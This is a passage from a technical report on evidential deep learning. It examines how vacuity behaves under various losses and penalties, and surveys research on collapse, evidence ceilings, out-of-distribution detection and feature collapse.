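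Pandey and Yu's correction adds the term −u log e_c to the loss, which decreases as the evidence e_c for the right class grows. Training treats the vacuity u as a constant. When an exponential converts raw outputs into evidence, the term's gradient with respect to the right class's raw output is −u, so it is strongest at zero evidence, where the other gradients vanish, and weakens as evidence accumulates. In the CIFAR-100 count, the correction reduced the number of images with a vacuity of at least 0.99 from 48,318 to 30.

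*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, an extended treatment released by Pandey, Choi and Yu in December 2025, calls the problem "learning-freeze" and applies the correction directly to the raw output. The new term, −u × o_c, switches off once o_c is positive. The paper also introduces an evidence function equal to exp(o) for negative outputs and o + 1 for positive ones, which keeps the exponential's slope at low evidence without its rapid growth. With well-chosen KL weights, the correction raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by less than half a percentage point for each of the three evidence functions tested. Its main benefit is protection against a badly chosen weight. At a KL weight of 1, accuracy was about 70% with the correction and 34% without it.

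The collapsed network in that comparison was better calibrated than the corrected one. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 1.6%, against 26.4% for the corrected network, because its uniformly low confidence matched its low accuracy. A more reliable check for collapse is to count the training examples whose vacuity is still near 1 and to compare the network's accuracy with that of a softmax network.

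Pandey and Yu also tested whether the correction improves vacuity as a familiarity signal, using images of house numbers as OOD inputs for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Without the correction, vacuity had an AUROC of 0.74 with ReLU, 0.81 with softplus and 0.880 with the exponential. Of the three, only the exponential beat the top softmax probability of an ordinary network, which scored 0.867. The correction raised the exponential's AUROC only slightly, to 0.883.

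### Evidence without a ceiling

Evidence can also grow too large. When the network is right, more evidence for the correct class always lowers the loss, and masking exempts that evidence from the penalty, so no finite amount is optimal. In the worked example with class 1 right, raising the evidence from 36 to 396 cuts the squared-error loss from 0.011 to 0.0001 and the vacuity from 0.10 to 0.01. Each extra unit of evidence lowers the loss by less, so in practice the evidence a network reaches depends on details such as how long it trains.

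McNamara notes that unbounded evidence can make a model overconfident. The network can also assign high evidence to unfamiliar inputs that share features with the training data, since it computes their evidence with the same weights. The symptom is vacuity close to zero on nearly every input.

One remedy is to remove the masking so that the penalty also covers the correct class. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analysed a loss that combines the expected cross-entropy with an unmasked KL penalty of weight λ. They showed that it pulls the output for each training example towards a Dirichlet distribution with 1/λ units of evidence for the labelled class and none for the others. A weight of 0.01, for example, sets a target of 100 units. This makes the ceiling on evidence explicit, but the designer sets it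 through λ, which affects how the trained value can be interpreted. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) also argues for regularising every class, and adds an output layer based on cosine similarity to limit the evidence.

Information-bottleneck evidential deep learning (IB-EDL), introduced in 2025 and tested on language models, limits evidence less directly. It adds a penalty, weighted by β, on how much information the network's internal representation retains. The aim is to keep only as much evidence as a correct prediction needs.

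IB-EDL replaces one setting that needs careful tuning with another, β. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) reports that the best β does not carry over between model sizes or datasets. On a set of science questions, the larger of two models had its lowest calibration error, 0.044, at β = 0.00009, and the smaller had its lowest, 0.054, at β = 0.0005. Using either model's best β for the other more than doubled the error.

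### Removing the standard parts of the loss

Chen and colleagues tested whether the standard method needs all its parts. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a softplus head and used six other image collections as OOD data. They made three changes, separately and together: tuning the prior weight W instead of fixing it at K, dropping the variance part of the squared error, and dropping the KL penalty. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Like AUROC, AUPR depends on how well the scores rank the inputs, but it also depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test, so AUPR and AUROC values are not comparable.

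| Changes to the standard method | Accuracy | Mean AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 0.823 |
| Tuned prior weight | 89.3% | 0.838 |
| No variance part | 88.3% | 0.824 |
| No KL penalty | 90.2% | 0.845 |
| No variance part or KL penalty | 90.2% | 0.851 |
| All three | 90.1% | 0.855 |

Dropping the KL penalty helped most. Dropping the variance part made almost no difference with the penalty in place, but raised scores by 0.006 to 0.010 without it. Scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between runs, so only the larger differences in the table are strong evidence. Dropping the penalty alone raised the AUPR on house numbers from 0.823 to 0.881 but lowered it slightly on faces and food. Pandey and Yu's correction, which Chen and colleagues tested in the same setting, scored 0.826.

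They object to the variance part because it reaches zero only with infinite evidence, so minimizing it always favors more evidence. This is true, but the error part also keeps falling as the right class gains evidence. Removing the variance part therefore weakens the push toward more evidence but does not limit how much evidence the network produces.

Their case against the KL penalty is stronger. Sensoy and colleagues wanted evidence to shrink to zero on images that the network misclassifies, but the penalty applies to every training image. If the evidence is (36, 9, 0, 0) and the true class is 1, the network predicts correctly, yet the 9 units for class 2 add a KL penalty of 2.93. Chen and colleagues argue that some evidence for a wrong class is reasonable, because a badly written 3 looks a little like an 8.

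The penalty also makes it harder to tell conflict from ignorance. Suppose inputs of a certain kind belong to class 1 half the time and class 2 the other half. Evidence of (18, 18, 0, 0) would describe them well, but with the penalty at full weight, its loss is 0.52 in squared error plus 4.49 in penalty. The loss for no evidence is only 0.90. Training therefore pushes such inputs towards high vacuity, even though the network has seen many of them and their uncertainty is aleatoric. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) suggest the same cause for their experimental finding that total evidence partly reflected which classes the network tended to confuse.

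Some evidence also supports keeping the penalty. Pandey and Yu found that without it, a CIFAR-100 network assigned low vacuity to nearly all test images. In the 2025 follow-up, a network trained without the penalty still gave low vacuity when deliberate tampering with the images ruined its accuracy, whereas a network trained with the penalty became less certain. Chen and colleagues themselves found that the penalty helped on images with added noise, and that removing it brought no consistent gain with only a few training examples per class.

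These findings are compatible because they concern different properties of vacuity, namely how well it ranks images and how large it is. In Chen and colleagues' standard network, familiar test images had 285 units of evidence on average and OOD images had 29, which correspond to vacuities of 0.03 and 0.26. Without the penalty, the averages were 1,172 and 471, or vacuities of 0.008 and 0.02. The second network ranked the images better, but a vacuity of 0.02 on its own would hardly suggest an unfamiliar input. Dropping the penalty is therefore more attractive when the user will set the alarm threshold from data than when the vacuity has to be interpretable on its own.

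### Whether to train on OOD samples

None of the losses so far includes an unfamiliar input. Prior Networks, the other 2018 proposal, do train on OOD samples, and Shen and colleagues write the loss as a sum of two parts:

- On familiar inputs, it measures the divergence between the network's Dirichlet distribution and a target with a large, fixed amount of evidence ν for the right class and none for the others.
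- On OOD samples, it measures the divergence from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a weight γ.

The fixed target also caps the evidence for the correct class. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters because swapping them changes its value. The original version needed an additional cross-entropy term to classify accurately. A later version reversed the order and could do better without that term.

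Shen and colleagues proved that several evidential methods with different theoretical justifications minimise this same loss with γ = 0. One of them is the expected cross-entropy with an unmasked penalty, where ν = 1/λ. They also fit Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss into the same framework, but without the masking. One of the main differences between these methods is therefore whether they use OOD samples. Davies and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their comparison, attributing the mixing of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in Sensoy and colleagues' method to the lack of OOD samples in training.

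Researchers train on OOD samples because a network's outputs can take any value on inputs that the loss never covers. Choosing these samples is difficult. An animal classifier trained with house numbers as its OOD data learns to produce little evidence for house numbers but may still produce a lot for an unknown animal. Some researchers have tried generating samples instead of collecting them. Chen and colleagues describe one method that uses a generative model to produce samples close to the training data, and an extension that adds distant ones. Generated samples still cover only the kinds of unfamiliar input that the generator can produce.

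A network trained on OOD images also needs to be tested on a different kind of OOD data. If the test images come from the same collection as the OOD training images, a high score shows only that the network recognises that collection. When the designer knows what sort of unfamiliar input to expect and can collect examples, training on them is the most direct way to raise vacuity on that input.

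## Interpreting vacuity on familiar inputs

If vacuity measures lack of knowledge, it should decrease on familiar inputs as the training set grows, and it should stay low on inputs that are familiar but ambiguous. For several common losses, the vacuity that minimizes the training loss is simple to derive. It does not decrease as the training set grows for one family of losses, and it does not stay low on familiar but ambiguous inputs for the original 2018 loss.

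### The value that training aims for

An expected cross-entropy loss with an unmasked KL penalty of weight λ pulls each training example towards 1/λ units of evidence for its labelled class. But similar inputs can have different labels, and a network that can't tell them apart has to compromise between targets. Shen and colleagues proved what the best compromise is. For an input x, the best-fitting parameters are

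α_k = 1 + ν × p(k | x), with ν = 1/λ,

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k for that input. (In the general version, starting parameters α_0 replace the 1s.) With λ = 0.01, an input that is a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time gets 71 for "cat", 31 for "dog" and 1 for every other class.

The proof uses the Dirichlet log density, which is Σ_k (α_k − 1) log p_k plus a constant. Averaging the targets' log densities over the possible labels gives, up to a constant, the log density of another Dirichlet whose parameters are the averages of the targets' parameters. Minimising the average divergence from the targets is therefore the same as minimising the divergence from this averaged Dirichlet.

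Since the class probabilities sum to 1, the Dirichlet strength is K + ν. The vacuity is then K / (K + ν) for every familiar input, however certain or ambiguous its label:

| λ | ν | Vacuity with 10 classes | Vacuity with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

A vacuity of 0.50 on a familiar image may therefore reflect only the choice of λ = 0.1 for a ten-class problem or λ = 0.01 for a hundred-class problem.

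The theorem assumes that the network can produce any output for any input and that training finds the minimum, so real networks will only approximate these values. The formula also applies to the equivalent losses, including the later version of Prior Networks on familiar inputs. The squared error without masking also has a fixed target, but there is no simple formula for it.

The choice of λ also changes the measured aleatoric uncertainty. In a ten-class problem, an image whose label is certain has a true aleatoric uncertainty of zero. With λ = 0.1, however, the target gives the correct class an expected probability of only 11/20 = 0.55, and the average entropy is 0.65 on the 0-to-1 scale. With λ = 0.0001, the probability is 0.999 and the average entropy is 0.004. Shen and colleagues saw the same dependence on λ in trained networks.

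### Ten tosses or a thousand

The formula does not include the number of training examples. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5 of 10 tosses and another in 500 of 1,000. The tally described earlier gives parameters of (6, 6) and (501, 501), with vacuities of 0.17 and 0.002. A loss with λ = 0.01 gives (51, 51) and a vacuity of 0.02 for both coins, which is too low for the coin tossed 10 times and too high for the one tossed 1,000 times.

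The difference comes from how often the penalty is applied. In Bayesian statistics, the starting distribution enters the calculation once for the whole data set, so its influence fades as data accumulate. An evidential loss applies the penalty to every training example, so the total penalty grows in step with the data. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point this out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* and consider shrinking λ as the number of examples N grows. For the coins, λ = 1/N would make ν equal to N and reproduce the tally exactly. They object that the designer would then be setting the uncertainty from outside.

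A classifier has a further problem, because the relevant count is the number of training examples that resemble the input, not the size of the training set. A photograph with thousands of similar training examples would need a different λ from one with three. Nobody knows these counts in advance, and vacuity was supposed to estimate them.

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training evidential networks on image sets of different sizes and measuring the networks' average epistemic uncertainty on held-out test images. Accuracy rose with more data, but uncertainty stayed almost constant. They measured uncertainty as mutual information rather than vacuity, but the theorem specifies the whole Dirichlet distribution, which determines both quantities.

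### Whether any loss can teach a network what it doesn't know

Using a coin as their test case, Bengs and colleagues set two minimum requirements for a loss that represents epistemic uncertainty faithfully. First, the average uncertainty must never rise as tosses accumulate, and must fall at some point. Second, as the number of tosses grows without limit, the predicted distribution must shrink to a single point at the coin's true chance of heads.

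They then argued that the usual losses fail. Without a penalty, the best prediction is a single point, even with very little data. After three coin tosses with two heads, for example, the loss is lowest when all belief is on a 2/3 chance of heads, because spreading belief around that value only adds variance. This result is sound. From two further theorems on penalised losses, they conclude that the distribution never shrinks to a point if λ is too large, and is a point whatever the sample size if λ is too small.

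Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of both theorems. Apart from a constant, the penalty is the negative of the distribution's differential entropy. The proofs take the entropy of a single point to be 0, but it is minus infinity. (A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which falls without limit as w shrinks.) A single point therefore has an infinite penalty at any positive λ and can never be the best prediction.

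The correction removes the theorem about small λ and extends the one about large λ to every positive λ. The strength stops at K + ν, so the distribution never shrinks to a point. Vacuity also fails the first requirement under these losses, because it stays at K / (K + ν) instead of falling.

The 2022 paper's own simulation seems to contradict this. It measured entropy on a grid of 1,000 bins, where the uniform distribution scores 9.97 bits. For a fair coin with λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.4 bits after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. However, for λ of 0.1 and above, the results depend almost entirely on λ divided by the number of tosses. For example, the entropy is 4.87 bits both for λ = 0.1 with 1,000 tosses and for λ = 10 with 100,000. This pattern would be expected if the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole sample, as in Bayesian statistics,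 rather than once per toss. In that case, the simulation provides little evidence about how evidential networks behave.

The 2022 results covered only the losses then in use. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any other loss could do better. They started from proper scoring rules, which are losses that forecasters minimise, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe. Cross-entropy is one, which is why it can train a classifier to give accurate probabilities. An evidential network would need a loss that is lowest when its output also accurately represents its uncertainty about those probabilities. They present a proof that no such loss exists under either of two sets of conditions, one for losses that favour sharp distributions and one for losses that favour flat ones.

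In the two-coin example from the start of the report, a person with belief (1, 1) and a person with belief (501, 501) both give the next toss a one-half chance of landing heads. If the loss depends only on the reported belief and the outcome of the toss, both people expect the same loss from any given report. The same reports are therefore best for both, so no such loss can make reporting their true belief the single best choice for each of them.

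The published theorem appears slightly too strong. In the two-class case, a loss that depends only on the mean of the distribution, such as the marginal-likelihood loss, seems to meet the first set of conditions, yet it never penalises a network for reporting its evidence accurately. It doesn't reward accurate reporting either, because the parameters (1, 1) and (501, 501) always get the same loss. So the practical conclusion still holds that class labels alone cannot train a network to report the right amount of evidence.

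Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level needs a prior, which influences how much uncertainty results. Shen and colleagues reply that the result applies only to losses that compare a prediction with a label. A network can also learn from a target distribution built, for example, from the predictions of many separately trained networks.

### Comparison with retrained networks

Judging whether vacuity is wrong on a given input requires a reference, and Jürgens and colleagues proposed one. It is the spread of probabilities that ordinary networks would give for that input if each were trained on a fresh training set of the same size. The more the networks disagree, the less the training data determine the prediction. An evidential network's predicted distribution should ideally match this spread. The reference depends on the choice of network and training method, and Jürgens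 and colleagues do not present it as the only correct measure of ignorance.

They tested this on an artificial two-class problem with a single numerical input, x. The probability of class 1 was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and all training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, so the range from 0.5 to 1 was unfamiliar. They built the reference from 100 resampled training sets and compared it with evidential networks trained on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

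With the expected cross-entropy and no penalty, the evidential networks showed almost no uncertainty. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened their distributions, but these still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Changing λ between 0 and 0.5 did not bring them much closer to the reference. The poor match on unfamiliar inputs suggests that this uncertainty would be a poor familiarity signal, although the test problem had only a single number as input and the result may not hold for images.

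The accompanying theorem is weaker than the experiment. It proves that, for any source of data, the evidential and reference distributions differ for some λ and some input, which leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could work. Shen and colleagues' formula resolves much of that question. With more training data, the retrained networks should agree more closely, while the formula's distribution stays the same, so a λ that suited one size of training set would not suit another. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget", a total amount of uncertainty for all the training examples together, which depends on λ.

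They also found a problem specific to the marginal-likelihood loss. This loss cannot distinguish parameters of (2, 2) from (20, 20) because both have the same mean, so without a penalty nothing determines the total evidence for an ambiguous input. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights, the learned parameters varied widely. Adding a penalty substantially reduced this variation.

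### Ambiguous inputs that look unfamiliar

Bengs and colleagues noted in 2022 that a flat distribution can have a cause other than ignorance. If a coin is heavily biased, a learner gains a lot by concentrating its belief near the true chance of heads. If the coin is fair, it gains little, and the penalty discourages concentration. A flat distribution may therefore mean only that "knowing the prediction does not matter".

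For the losses covered by the formula, this does not affect vacuity, because the strength is K + ν whether the coin is fair or biased. It does affect vacuity under Sensoy and colleagues' loss, which combines the squared error with a masked penalty. In the earlier four-class example, where a familiar kind of input belongs to class 1 half the time and class 2 otherwise, evidence of (18, 18, 0, 0) had a far higher loss than no evidence. The loss is lowest at an amount of evidence between these two, very close to zero.

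To find it, give classes 1 and 2 the same parameter a, and leave the others at 1. The squared-error loss, including its variance part, simplifies to

(a² + 3a + 5) / [(a + 1)(2a + 3)].

Whichever label occurs, the masking resets one of the two a's to 1 and leaves the other, so the penalty is

log [a(a + 1)(a + 2) / 6] − (a − 1) [1/a + 1/(a + 1) + 1/(a + 2)].

At the full weight of λ = 1, the totals are:

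| a | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 1.25 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.303 | 1.017 |
| 19 | 0.52 | 4.49 | 5.01 |

The loss is lowest at a ≈ 1.245, which is about a quarter of a unit of evidence for each of classes 1 and 2. Any evidence for class 3 or 4 raises the loss. The strength is therefore 4.49 and the vacuity is 4 / 4.49 = 0.89. Even after training on a million such inputs, the loss is lowest at a vacuity close to 1, the value for a completely unfamiliar input.

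The labels don't need to be evenly split for this to happen. If class 1 is right nine times out of ten, the same calculation gives class 1 about 5 units of evidence, for a vacuity of 0.44. If the label is always class 1, however, the masking removes the penalty on the evidence for that class, and the best vacuity is 0. One contrary label in ten, which could simply be a labelling mistake, is therefore enough to raise the best vacuity of a familiar input from 0 to 0.44.

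Lowering λ reduces the effect. The next table compares the loss of 2018 with the losses covered by the formula, again for four classes:

| λ | 2018 loss, label certain | 2018 loss, label evenly split | Losses covered by the formula, either input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

In the last column, vacuity is the same for clear and ambiguous inputs, as it should be for a familiarity signal. In the 2018 columns, vacuity partly measures disagreement between labels at every λ shown. The values in all columns are the best ones for each kind of input considered alone. A real network uses the same weights for all inputs, so its outputs will differ from these values.

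Davies and colleagues found a matching pattern in trained networks. They trained 90 small networks on handwritten digits, using the marginal-likelihood loss with the masked penalty. For each digit, they compared the network's uncertainty with its recall, the share of that digit's images it classified correctly. The correlation was −0.998, so digits that the networks often got wrong had higher uncertainty. Zeros tended to have high recall and low uncertainty, and nines the reverse. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, was weaker at −0.85, so a few extreme cases may have strengthened the first correlation.

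The correlations were only −0.40 and −0.49 for Prior Networks and another method that trains on OOD samples. Davies and colleagues blame the masked penalty, and the split-label calculation supports that explanation. However, the experiment does not isolate the penalty, because the other methods differ in several ways.

In a second test, they discarded everything except the Dirichlet strength and trained simple classifiers to guess the true class from that one number:

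| Data | Classes | Accuracy from the strength alone | Accuracy of the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 94% | 94% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 76% | 80% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 38% | 98% |

For film reviews, the Dirichlet strength alone was enough to predict whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the network's full output. The strength had collapsed to roughly one value for each predicted class. If vacuity measured only familiarity, it would be nearly useless for telling familiar classes apart. Here, an alarm threshold between the two values would flag most reviews of one kind and hardly any of the other. With a Prior Network, the accuracy from the strength alone fell to 55% on the reviews, close to guessing.

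Confusion between classes does not obviously explain such a clean separation, since the network classified 94% of the reviews correctly. Davies and colleagues leave the stronger effect in language models for later work. One possible contributor is that neither the marginal-likelihood loss nor the masked penalty limits the evidence for the right class, so the amount of evidence can differ from class to class.

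### Ranking inputs without a meaningful scale

Jürgens and colleagues observed that OOD detection needs only relative vacuity values, which answers the objection to evidential networks that λ sets the scale. If every familiar input has a vacuity of about 0.001 and unfamiliar inputs have 0.01, both values are small, but a threshold between them separates the two groups perfectly.

Shen and colleagues' experiments support the defence. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested them on house numbers, clothing, other small photographs and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Smaller values of λ gave a higher average AUROC. At λ = 0.0001, training with expected cross-entropy and an unmasked penalty gave AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.99 on the four collections when mutual information was the score. The best detectors therefore had a target vacuity on familiar images, 0.001, that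 makes the least sense as a measure of ignorance. A likely reason is that a smaller λ allows a wider range of strengths. With ten classes, the target strength on familiar inputs is 20 at λ = 0.1, only twice the minimum of 10, but about a thousand times the minimum at λ = 0.0001.

The defence doesn't cover ambiguity, because ambiguity changes the order of the inputs as well as the scale. Under the 2018 loss at λ = 1, the evenly split input has a vacuity of 0.89, while an unfamiliar input with one unit of evidence has a vacuity of 0.80. The detector would therefore rank the familiar input as the less familiar of the two, and no threshold can correct this. The size of the problem depends on how many ambiguous inputs the detector receives, and a benchmark of clearly labelled photographs contains few.

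Shen and colleagues suggest interpreting evidential networks as energy-based OOD detectors rather than as measures of uncertainty. The energy of an input is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator, and high energy indicates an unfamiliar input. With an exponential head, the Dirichlet strength equals this denominator plus K, the number of classes. Vacuity and energy computed from the same logits therefore rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC.

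The training methods are also alike. One energy-based method, from 2020, adds a term to the cross-entropy loss that pushes energy below one limit on familiar inputs and above another on OOD samples. If the energy is −log S and the limits are −log ν and −log K, the term pushes the strength S up to at least ν on familiar inputs and down to K on OOD samples. Prior Networks are trained toward nearly the same values.

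If this reading is right, the Dirichlet theory should matter little for detection. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and target Dirichlet parameters. The targets were 1 + 1/λ for the labelled class and 1 for the others. Detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was about as good as before. Detection seems to depend on training the network to raise the sum of its Dirichlet parameters on familiar inputs. Evidential losses without OOD samples include only this half of the energy-based procedure.

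## Why vacuity rises on some unfamiliar inputs and not on others

When an evidential network is trained without OOD samples, the training loss doesn't directly constrain its outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks with the same outputs on every training image have the same loss, even if one produces no evidence for a photograph of a bottle and the other produces a thousand units.

A better loss or score cannot remove this gap entirely. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. For any detector, someone could build a test set from unfamiliar inputs that get low scores. When vacuity does rise on an unfamiliar input, it rises because of how the network generalises.

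### Evidence from learned features

The last layer of a classifier computes each raw output as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, the bias. The features are numbers from the earlier layers, and many respond to a particular pattern, such as a hoof or a pointed ear.

A hypothetical classifier of cats, dogs and horses has a ReLU head and three separate features for each class. Each feature adds 4 to its class's raw output when present, and every bias is −2.

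| Input | Features present | Evidence (cat, dog, horse) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | three horse features | 0, 0, 10 | 0.23 |
| Bottle | none | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Deer | two horse features | 0, 0, 6 | 0.33 |
| Zebra | three horse features | 0, 0, 10 | 0.23 |
| Fox | two cat and two dog features | 6, 6, 0 | 0.20 |

The network has learned nothing about bottles, but the bottle gets a vacuity of 1 because it has none of the patterns that produce evidence. Although the deer, the zebra and the fox are also absent from the training data, they have some of those patterns and get low vacuity.

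Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed that detectors based on raw outputs work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They studied ordinary classifiers, but their explanation should also apply to vacuity, because an evidential head turns larger raw outputs into more evidence.

They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the strongly active features for each image. Images from the six known classes had about ten on average, and images from the other four about six. In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. They blurred the objects in known images to identify which features responded to the objects themselves. For the image that scored as most novel, weaker responses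 from features that normally count towards the predicted class lowered the top raw output by 6.2, while all other features together lowered it by 1.3.

The same experiment also shows how detection fails. Those familiar features contributed more to the top raw output on the new objects that scored as least novel than on an average known image.

### What remains when no feature responds

The bottle's vacuity depends on the biases as well as the missing features. If every bias were 1 instead of −2, the bottle would get one unit of evidence per class and a vacuity of 0.50.

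Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of these constants in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight image and text datasets, they found that predictions tended towards a single output as the inputs became less familiar. This output was often close to the best prediction a network could make without using its input, which for an ordinary classifier is each class's frequency in the training data. In the networks they examined, the features of unfamiliar inputs were poorly aligned with the weights of the later layers, so the signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases dominated.

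These are averages over many images, so a network can still give a confident wrong answer on a single input, as the softmax network did on the rotated digit.

Kang and colleagues did not test evidential losses, but the best constant output can be calculated for these losses and depends heavily on which one is used. With four equally common classes and the 2018 loss at full penalty, this output has about 0.05 units of evidence per class and a vacuity of 0.95, so a network that reverted to it would strongly flag the input as unfamiliar. Under the losses covered by Shen and colleagues' formula, the Dirichlet strength is K + ν for any mix of labels, so the best constant output has the same vacuity as a familiar input.

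Vacuity could still rise when the features shrink only partway to zero. Suppose ν is 100, there are ten classes, and an exponential head gives a familiar image 100 units of evidence for its class and 0.01 for each of the others. The best constant output is 10 units for every class. If the features shrink to half their size, the raw outputs are halfway between these two cases, which gives 31.6 units for the image's original class and 0.32 for each of the others. Vacuity is then 0.22, compared with 0.09 at either end. This could explain how Shen and colleagues' networks detected OOD images well, but it also suggests that vacuity could fall again on even less familiar images.

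### The 2018 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues ran three tests on unfamiliar images. In the first, they rotated a digit and plotted the network's uncertainty at angles from 0 to 180 degrees. This is the only test that shows vacuity itself, and it uses a single image.

For the second test, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested it on images of letters from notMNIST. For the third, they trained a larger network on five CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and tested it on the other five (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer). Every prediction in these tests had to be wrong, so they wanted high uncertainty. They compared the evidential network with an ordinary softmax network, an ensemble of separately trained networks and several Bayesian methods. The evidential network's predictions were the most uncertain in both tests. Its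 accuracy on familiar images was similar to the others', at 99.3% on digits and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes it was trained on.

However, the second and third tests measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean prediction, not by vacuity, because Sensoy and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with methods that do not produce a vacuity. Entropy does not distinguish missing evidence from evenly spread evidence, so these results show that the predictions were close to uniform, but not that the evidence was low.

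The plots also covered only the unfamiliar images. A network that gave near-uniform predictions for everything would look excellent in them but be useless as a detector. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) report a similar case in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. They trained a standard evidential network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers. The squared distance between its predictions and the uniform distribution was only 0.05, compared with 0.42 for an ensemble, but its AUROC was 0.75, compared with the ensemble's 0.96. The evidential network was also uncertain about many familiar images, with an average accuracy of 75%.

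The method did better when the familiar images were handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 0.91 on Japanese characters and 0.92 on characters from many other alphabets. Results on photographs varied much more from run to run, and the AUROC on house numbers had a standard deviation of 0.15. Chen and colleagues' simplified version of the method reached 0.91 on house numbers with much less variation. Success on digits is therefore weak evidence that an evidential network will work on photographs.

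### Inputs far outside the training range

The first step of Hein and colleagues' proof about softmax confidence also applies to evidential networks. As an input to a ReLU network is scaled up, it moves along a ray from the origin and eventually stays in one region where the network is linear, because there are finitely many such regions and a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. From there on, each raw output has the form

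o_k(t) = a_k + s_k t,

where t is the distance along the ray and the slope s_k depends on the direction.

If the slope for any class is positive, the evidence for that class grows without limit, so the Dirichlet strength S also grows and the vacuity K / S tends to 0. If every slope is negative, all the evidence disappears and vacuity tends to 1. The table shows both cases for a two-class network with a ReLU head. In direction A the raw outputs are 1 + 0.5t and 4 − t, and in direction B they are 1 − 0.5t and 4 − t.

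| t | A: evidence | A: vacuity | A: top softmax probability | B: evidence | B: vacuity | B: top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1, 4 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0, 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 6, 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 51, 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In direction A, vacuity rises at first and then falls, so the most distant input looks the most familiar. With an exponential head, vacuity would fall much faster because evidence would grow exponentially instead of linearly.

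Softmax becomes confident in both directions because it only requires the slopes to differ. Vacuity has an advantage in direction B, where both slopes are negative, but such directions may be rare when there are many classes. If each slope were independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, all would be negative in a quarter of directions with two classes and in about one in a thousand with ten. Trained slopes are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

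In a small problem, evidence can fall in every direction away from the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) trained an evidential network on single numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves centred at −0.4 and 0.4. Its evidence was highest near 0, where the training data were densest, and fell on both sides, whereas an ordinary classifier became more confident as inputs moved away from 0.

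The peak at 0 is surprising because the two labels are equally likely there. With the loss Hölle and colleagues describe, any positive weight on the penalty makes zero evidence the best output for such an input. They used early stopping, which may have ended training before the penalty had much effect. The experiment shows that evidence can decrease away from the data, but not that this loss reliably makes it do so.

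Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training point. Far from the data, all the raw outputs of a radial basis function network approach 0. A ReLU head would then give a vacuity of 1, but an exponential head would give one unit of evidence per class and a vacuity of 0.50.

Pixel values have fixed limits, so the ray argument applies more directly to physical measurements. If a sensor starts reporting millimetres instead of metres, its readings become a thousand times larger. A practitioner can test a network for this weakness by multiplying held-out inputs by 2, 10 and 100 and plotting their vacuity to see whether it falls as the inputs grow. A simple check that each measurement lies within its training range would catch such inputs without using the network.

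### Feature collapse

The zebra in the invented classifier has the same three feature values as a horse because no feature responds to its stripes. This is feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar class. Inputs with identical features have identical raw outputs and therefore identical vacuity, so changing the evidence function, the prior weight or the alarm threshold cannot separate them.

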